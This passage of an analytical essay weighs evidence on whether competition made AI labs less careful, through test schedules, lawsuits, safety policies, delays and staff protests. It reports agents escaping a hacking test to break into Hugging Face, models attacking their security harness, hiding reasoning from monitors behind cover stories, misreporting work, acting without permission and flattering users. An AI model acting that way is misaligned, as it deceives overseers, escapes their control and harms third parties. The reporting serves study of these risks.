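*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that this expectation is fragile. Its participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it, and less likely when they were ahead. Their first choices also predicted their later ones. Attitudes to risk alone didn't explain the pattern, so replacing a bold executive with a cautious one might change less than reducing the competitive pressure on whoever is in charge. These analyses were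 exploratory, and participants in an idealised game don't have investors or a safety team to answer to. Still, the results fit the first model's prediction that a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese lab DeepSeek may be a successful AI company with normal hours, which would be hard to explain if competition compelled overwork. Royle (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't do overtime*, reports a discussion between Liang and his staff, which Tencent Technology obtained and transcribed. "We generally don't work overtime," Liang said. He said this was because research needs a relaxed environment and DeepSeek does very few things. He also said that staff had no performance targets, that he hoped assigned work would take up no more than half of their time, and that they could do whatever they wanted with the rest.

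Liang was talking to people who knew their own hours, so an outright falsehood would have been embarrassing. But employees may not want to contradict a founder worth $37.9 billion, and Royle quotes none of them. Liang also had reasons to describe the company this way, since relaxed conditions attract researchers and 996 is illegal in China. "Generally" leaves room for sprints before a release, and Liang may not count evenings spent on people's own projects as overtime.

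Liang's other remarks suggest that staff could work long hours without being told to. He described DeepSeek as "driven by a vision" that nobody had written down. Kunda found similarly loose instructions and strong shared purpose at Tech, where engineers drove themselves very hard. The lack of targets could remove one reason to compete over hours, or it could leave people guessing how much work is enough. Liang's account is decent evidence that DeepSeek's management doesn't formally demand overtime, but weak evidence about how long its engineers work.

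If he is right about the hours, DeepSeek competes with the American labs for users without making its engineers compete with each other to prove their commitment by staying late. Its app had about 173 million downloads in the year and a half after January 2025. DeepSeek may be able to keep shorter hours because it does fewer things. OpenAI and Google maintain many products for very large numbers of customers, so they couldn't copy DeepSeek's hours without giving up some products or hiring more people.

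Alibaba, Tencent and JD.com have all relied on 996, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, called it a "great blessing" in 2019. This makes it harder to attribute shorter hours at another Chinese technology company to national culture or a lack of local competition. Companies under similar competitive pressure can apparently choose quite different hours, at least as their founders describe them.

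## Release schedules and safety testing in company records and lawsuits

Companies facing similar competition can choose how long to test a model before releasing it, just as they can choose different working hours. Showing that competition made a release less careful requires evidence of four steps: a rival does something, leaders set or move a deadline in response, the deadline changes what engineers and testers do, and the tests get shorter or worse. Leaders announce launch dates but rarely explain how they chose them, and most of what outsiders know about testing time comes from anonymous staff. The evidence is therefore usually strong for one or two steps and weak for the others. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which seems to have had more leaks and lawsuits than its rivals but isn't necessarily less careful.

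### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. The company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the tests had taken a single week. This person thought that was enough time to complete them, but admitted that the schedule was "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

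The two sides disagree about whether a week of testing was enough, but the length is well supported because someone defending the process confirmed it. The Post's report is much weaker evidence that the rush let a dangerous model through. The tests covered threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o posed a catastrophic risk of that kind.

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. They allege that Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google, compressing months of planned safety testing into one week. Seven more lawsuits made much the same claim that November. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

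The dates fit the families' claim, but a company might choose the day before a rival's conference for publicity without shortening any tests. The suits' account of a single week closely matches the Post's report, so it may not be independent evidence. Internal emails about the choice of date would be much better evidence. Even if the families are right about the date, more time for the catastrophic-risk tests might not have protected Adam, because those tests weren't designed to check how a model treats a vulnerable person over months of conversation. A longer schedule would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to check for that.

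### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times, which spoke to eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to check its latest models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, whereas testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The sources blamed competition, and some thought the tests had become less thorough as the models became more dangerous.

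OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This could explain some of the change. A program can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, and testers can often reuse a test built for one model on the next. But one person who tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. To find them in a week, testers would have had to work about nine times as fast. Automation might speed up testing that much for a known danger, but it is less likely to help find one that nobody has thought to test for.

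OpenAI released o3 on April 16, five days after the newspaper's report. METR wrote that it had tested the model before release in a relatively short time and with simple tools. Its on-the-record account supports the complaint about time, but METR's schedule doesn't show how long OpenAI's own staff had.

The Financial Times also reported a concern that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. Testing an earlier version saves time because engineers can keep improving the model while the testers work. This is reasonable if the later changes are small, but someone working to the same launch date has to check that they are.

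Later that month OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's published account, automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It had no specific test for flattery. One cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward a model for pleasing people.

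In this account, the testers noticed the fault in time, but the leaders trusted the measurements more. Ali and colleagues' interviewees described the same thing at other technology companies. The account doesn't list a rival or a deadline as a cause. More days of testing would have helped only if they had produced a measurement that supported the testers' impression.

### The "code red" memo

On December 1, 2025, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT, according to The Wall Street Journal and The Information. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier, which outperformed OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. Altman delayed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. He wanted ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. He encouraged employees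 to transfer temporarily to this work and arranged a daily call for those in charge of it.

This is the clearest case of a rival's product changing the daily work of engineers at another lab. It is less clear how much choice they had, because a request from the chief executive during a declared emergency is hard to refuse, even if encouraging a temporary transfer sounds gentler than Meta's "drafting".

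OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, ten days after the memo. According to the Wall Street Journal, some employees had asked for more time to improve it, and executives overruled them. Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's products, said the company had been working on the model for many months. She said the code red had brought the model more resources but wasn't the reason for releasing it that week. Both accounts could be true, since executives could have refused to delay a model that had already been in development for months.

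The employees reportedly wanted to make the model better, not necessarily safer, and the reports don't mention anyone shortening a safety test. Moving people from advertising to reliability might even have made ChatGPT more dependable. The goal itself may have been the bigger danger. Altman's memo called for better use of "user signals", the same broad kind of information that had helped make GPT-4o flatter users. A team with a few weeks to make a product more popular has an obvious reason to rely on what users like, but it is only an inference that this made anyone less careful.

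### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over models that the company was still testing. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. KQED reports that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in a service they could reach, then worked their way through the company's research computers to one that was connected to the internet. They had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

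The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the state, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before an attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and withheld information from investigators. The state blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

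California makes these claims "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that a plaintiff thinks something is true without knowing it first-hand. No court has decided yet whether they are true. The state says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a number, although the count may include minor incidents. The claim about culture is much harder to prove, and the complaint's introduction names no rival or launch date that led an engineer to skip a precaution.

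OpenAI's own publications support part of the state's case. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the full extent of their hacking ability. This is a sensible reason, since a model that refuses to hack won't reveal how well it can, but reducing safeguards makes it more important to contain the test. OpenAI also admitted in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it hadn't monitored every training and testing run in which models used tools and had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest.

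OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. That gives a company racing its competitors a reason to monitor less, but it doesn't show that OpenAI left the gap to save time. Its engineers may have misjudged which runs were dangerous.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, as Barmann reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). The company also said it had improved safety since the summer, according to Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. Good evidence supports the first claim. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes during their own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling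 risks* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models in its hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and only two involving an OpenAI model. This helps OpenAI answer the charge that it was unusually careless, but it is a weaker defence against the charge of haste, because a fault shared by every lab could also result from the race between them.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state's attorney general accuses them of suppressing internal safety warnings and releasing ChatGPT while hiding its dangers, especially to children. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying they had "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of kids". The suit also refers to two shootings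 whose alleged perpetrators reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. OpenAI defended its models' answers to the alleged perpetrators, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*. If Florida can produce the internal warnings, they could show how much influence engineers had, including who objected, how long before a launch, and who overruled them.

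The evidence for each link in the main cases is as follows.

| Case | Rival's move | Deadline | Staff's work | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Google's conference the next day is on record; families allege that it determined the date | Launch date on record | Staff told the Post that they had to hurry | A team member confirmed that tests took one week |
| o3, April 2025 | Anonymous sources blame competition in general | Launch date on record | Some testers reportedly had less than a week | METR confirmed a short test; effect on safety unknown |
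| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Press reports link the memo to Gemini 3 | Launch date on record; its link to Google is disputed | The memo moved staff to ChatGPT | Any loss of care is inferred |
| Escape from a test, July 2026 | Inferred | None known | OpenAI confirms testing with reduced safeguards | OpenAI admits gaps in monitoring; California alleges that haste caused them |

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

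OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers which dangerous abilities the company tests for, what protections a model needs, and the possibility that a rival might be less careful. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject them. A board committee oversees those decisions. A tester who finds a serious problem can therefore start a process that delays a release, but the tester can't decide the outcome.

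In April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report on shorter tests, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. It said that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

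A reasonable argument for this is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing the same help may inconvenience OpenAI's honest customers without stopping many criminals. The argument is weaker when a second dangerous model adds to the harm, for example because it has many more users or is easier to use.

The promise to remain more protective than a rival is also a weak limit on its own. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 on a scale of 0 to 10. If a careless rival released a model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could cut its own to 4 and still keep the promise. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent the cut, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any such adjustment, so the clause is evidence of what the company would consider, not evidence that a rival has already made it less careful.

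In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach and published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new laws. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives outsiders a way to challenge a company that breaks its commitments. A watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February. OpenAI disputed the claim, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

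Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Its original policy, from 2023, had committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors kept going. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped, the least careful developers would set the pace, and that safety researchers need the most advanced models. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk.

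Kaplan's explanation is direct evidence that competition changed a safety policy, because a company leader gave competition as a reason, but it doesn't show that Anthropic shortened any particular test. The change probably matters most to staff who want to stop a training run. A researcher who found that safeguards had fallen behind could point to the company's public promise under the old policy, but now has to persuade leaders that stopping is worth losing ground to competitors, which is a much harder argument to win. But a promise that a company would break under pressure gives staff and the public false confidence, so an honest weaker promise may be better.

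### Models that OpenAI held back

Companies have also delayed models while rivals released theirs. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model, which users could download and run themselves, for the second time in four weeks, saying the company needed more time for safety tests. The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2 model the same week, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. OpenAI had a particularly strong reason to wait because it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas it can withdraw a faulty ChatGPT update within days. It released the model in August.

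The slowdown in the summer of 2026 was more disruptive. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks and affected much of the company's model development, Seetharaman reported. On August 7, OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in an upcoming model called Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company expanded its tests and stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold until August 28.

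According to OpenAI's account, this decision changed engineers' daily work. They had to isolate programs that run code written by a model, cut risky experiments off from the internet and remove shared services that an agent might exploit. They moved safety and alignment experiments to the new environments first, so safety researchers' experiments took priority over capabilities researchers' at least for a while. The monitoring system now pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This gives ordinary staff the authority to stop an expensive run without first persuading an executive, but it also means more people are on call at night.

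OpenAI said the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had reasons besides caution to accept them. TechSpot notes that the announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. The incident had also embarrassed OpenAI and exposed it to lawsuits. Still, the documented failure is the most likely cause of the pause, which came soon afterward and concerned the systems involved.

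The delay was also short. On September 1, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was the first to reach the company's critical threshold for hacking, but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra that month. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security system. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. These results suggest that the extra weeks made the model safer, but OpenAI designed the test, and some of the improvement came from research that had begun long before the incident.

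Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help, but less honest about what it had done. It was also more likely to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

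This is the best evidence that testers at a frontier lab can change what it releases. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision under her own name, and the company's own tests had found the two faults she described. The product was close to launch and more capable than the one it would have replaced. It remains unknown how the researchers' concerns led to the decision, or whether anyone senior opposed it.

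OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Customers who give an agent access to their files don't want one that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, and another escape would have been disastrous for the company after the summer. A company that didn't care about catastrophic risk might have made the same decision. The case is therefore weaker evidence about how OpenAI would treat a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

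OpenAI also lost less than it might seem, because it released a more capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the date planned for its predecessor. Frequent releases can make it easier to cancel a bad one. A company that launches a model every few weeks can drop one and wait for the next, whereas a company that launches once a year would lose most of a year's work. But frequent releases also leave less time to test each model.

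OpenAI has also tried to make these decisions less dependent on individual judgment. While preparing GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, the company introduced alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use, according to its safety overview. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day the press reported the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, proposed that companies be required to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It described a full safety case, the kind of structured argument used for aircraft and nuclear plants, as an aspiration. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Written tests that can block a model should make it easier for junior engineers to object, since they can point to a failed test instead of a personal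 opinion.

### Anthropic's delays

In April 2026, Anthropic gave just over 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, so that they could strengthen their defences. It said it didn't plan a general release. Axios pointed out that no regulator required the restriction. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. The two months of restricted access gave defenders some time, though Anthropic could also present the restriction as proof of how powerful its models were.

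On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more powerful.

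Anthropic voluntarily paused pretraining nine months after dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, so a weaker written policy doesn't necessarily mean less caution in practice. But a voluntary delay is easier to end than a promised one. If a rival releases a much better model in December, Anthropic's leaders can restart pretraining early without breaking any rule.

The delay also weakens the claim, made by many AI leaders in 2026, that a lab can't slow down unless everyone does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer, but researchers and executives increasingly looked to governments and rivals for restraint, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, opposed a pause because China wouldn't join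 it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was sceptical for a different reason and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for compulsory outside audits. A lab can evidently slow down alone for several weeks, but it is unclear whether it could do so for a year without losing its staff, customers and investors.

The effect of a six-week training delay depends on what the company does in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. This is plausible because researchers can keep running small experiments while they wait and apply what they learn to the delayed run. The company can also use the chips reserved for pretraining for other work, and rival labs don't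 stop. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so it depends on assumptions about how much each kind of research contributes.

The effect on safety could be larger than the effect on timing. Six weeks would give security engineers time to close a known gap before there is a valuable new model to steal, and would let alignment researchers change the training data while that is still easy. Amodei's announcement states these aims, but it is an inference that the engineers who would have run the pretraining are now doing this work rather than preparing a faster run in January.

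The 14-day wait probably delays research even less. If a new model makes capabilities research 10% faster than the previous one did, researchers who wait two weeks to use it lose 1.4 days of work at the old pace. If it makes them twice as fast, they lose 14 days. The rule therefore delays research most when a model is a large advance, which is also when testers most need two weeks to study it before their colleagues use it to build the next one.

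## Resignations, petitions and dismissals

Before executives decided to delay models in 2026, some of their engineers and researchers had publicly asked for more caution. People who resign in protest or criticise their employer under their own names usually risk money or a job, so their actions are better evidence of what staff value than anonymous complaints to reporters. The companies' responses also give some idea of how much power staff have.

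### From the Altman letter to the "right to warn"

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

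The letter demanding Altman's return is still the clearest case of AI staff forcing their employer to change course, but they used their power to restore a chief executive, not to make the company more careful. Microsoft's job offer removed most of the risk of signing. A planned share sale valuing the company at $86 billion gave employees a financial reason to want the crisis over. Anyone who doubted Altman would also have found it awkward to be one of the few who didn't sign.

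Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team after he left, and he joined Anthropic by the end of the month.

Few people who left OpenAI spoke so openly, and Vox soon reported one reason. The company had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage it, and those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused even though he expected this to cost about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It then dropped the terms and released former staff from them. The silence of people who left before then is therefore very weak evidence that they were content.

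In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they worried about weren't yet illegal. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

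### Jacob Coxon's resignation

By 2026 critics inside the labs were much more willing to give their names. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

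Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. In his account, researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also said that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such technology. According to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), he said Anthropic was racing to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible lab. Executives use much the same belief to justify building AI quickly, but Coxon saw it as part of the danger.

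Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, according to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Giving up shares shortly before a stock-market listing makes his stated reasons more credible, though he may have kept some shares from his years at OpenAI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. But the reasons he gave were judgments about the AI race, not accounts of specific incidents such as a manager ignoring a failed test. Outsiders can learn from them what a capabilities researcher feared, but not whether Anthropic handled a particular model carelessly.

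Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Several other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns. Hubinger's estimate is personal and can't be checked against past cases. His statement about the missing plan is more useful evidence, because he leads that work and had little to gain by admitting it.

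Hubinger and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to stay. Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly, whereas Hubinger believed that Anthropic was "trying its best". If Hubinger is right, someone who resigns gives up a chance to make the technology safer, but if Coxon is right, those who stay help to speed up the race even if they don't intend to.

### The "pacing the frontier" petition

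AI company staff published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) six weeks before Coxon resigned and a week after news of the attack on Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures on July 28, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and 1,171 a day later. Huxiu reports in *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026) that the organisers verified signers' identities.

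The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They say society may then need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore ask the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

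This is a request for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown, so a person who wanted to continue at full speed for another year could sign without contradiction. Some of the press missed this difference, including CNN, whose story ABC7 Los Angeles ran as *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). OpenAI said in its statement of support that the world might have to control the pace at some point.

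Most signers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Many were senior, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Leike, now at Anthropic, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the petition from their official accounts, so their employees took little risk by signing. Meta's staff may have taken more, because Mark Zuckerberg published an objection the same day. He argued that preaching doom and centralising control over AI was more dangerous. Other critics suspected that leading companies that had lost ground wanted to use regulation to change the rules.

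The petition suggests that many people at rival labs would accept limits that applied to everyone. It is weak evidence of a revolt, because it contains no demands on the signers' own employers and some of the people who set those companies' pace signed it. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He also wanted labs to start designing mechanisms for it voluntarily, before the government became involved.

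Common knowledge matters because a person may hold back only for fear of acting alone. Suppose 60 of a lab's 100 researchers would refuse to start a risky training run if at least 40 others refused too. If each of them thinks only ten colleagues feel the same way, all 60 will go along with it. A public list of names could change what they do without changing anyone's opinion about the risk. But a list of people who want an international agreement doesn't show how many would refuse to do their work.

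### Influence over policy and donations

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that a small group of elite researchers has gained extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other labs. Researchers and other employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Greg Brockman scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

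OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company ultimately based its positions on what it saw in its own technology. Curi also quotes a source close to the Trump administration who complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. The source disliked that result, so had no reason to flatter the researchers, but may have found them a convenient explanation for why the company kept changing its position.

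Brockman's donation is the most specific example, since staff objected to a particular group and he then withheld a particular sum. But by then the public had turned against AI and OpenAI was under scrutiny for its escaped agents, and either could have made the donation look unwise. Curi notes that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it. The researchers probably had some influence, but OpenAI might have taken the same positions a few months later without them.

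Staff at other companies have had mixed results. Researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a Pentagon deal, whereas Google signed one despite Alex Turner's lobbying. Employees may find it easier to influence a company's public positions than its core business. Supporting an audit bill, for example, is a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than giving up a model.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

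OpenAI dismissed three employees who had spoken frankly in public, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Three weeks before the dismissals, on September 11, the safety researcher Tomek Korbak wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni had posted the day before that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programmes, had warned about the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself.

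OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that three researchers it dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also alleged a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). After the three published their side, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what any of the three did.

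The three gave different accounts of their cases. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

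Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by human monitors. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information.

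OpenAI's two explanations to the press don't fully match. The Straits Times reports that the violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, which supports Korbak's account. But Forlini writes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and the rules in force when the researchers sent them. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, Korbak may have had no clear rule to break, or he may have honestly misjudged how much he could share. The timing fits retaliation, since all three had been outspoken and worked on safety. It also fits an ordinary leak inquiry, which would start with people who had access to secrets and regular contact with outsiders.

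The dismissals could frighten other staff whichever explanation is true. Colleagues who don't know which act led to a dismissal are safest avoiding anything similar, including calls to an evaluator that are part of their job. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use their case as an excuse to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and in November it named METR as one of four outside assessors that would work inside the company.

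### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. In late November, they said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

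The sources gave technical reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by bypassing their safeguards. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. But the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story". A team that relies on this reasoning could then approve a model it should have stopped.

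Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people who knew about the models feared that leaders would put profit first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and pointed to its delay in pretraining.

Anthropic's spokesperson also made a fair objection to the proposal to withhold models from release, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, before any public release. A lab that kept its best model internal could also use it to speed up its research, so withholding it should do little to reassure staff who worry mainly about self-improving AI. It might still protect the public from criminals who would misuse a released model.

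This account fits the companies' own actions, including OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. It is weaker evidence of how many employees are worried, because "many employees" is the sources' impression of their colleagues. Alarmed employees have more reason to talk to a reporter and probably have more alarmed friends.

### Who has leverage

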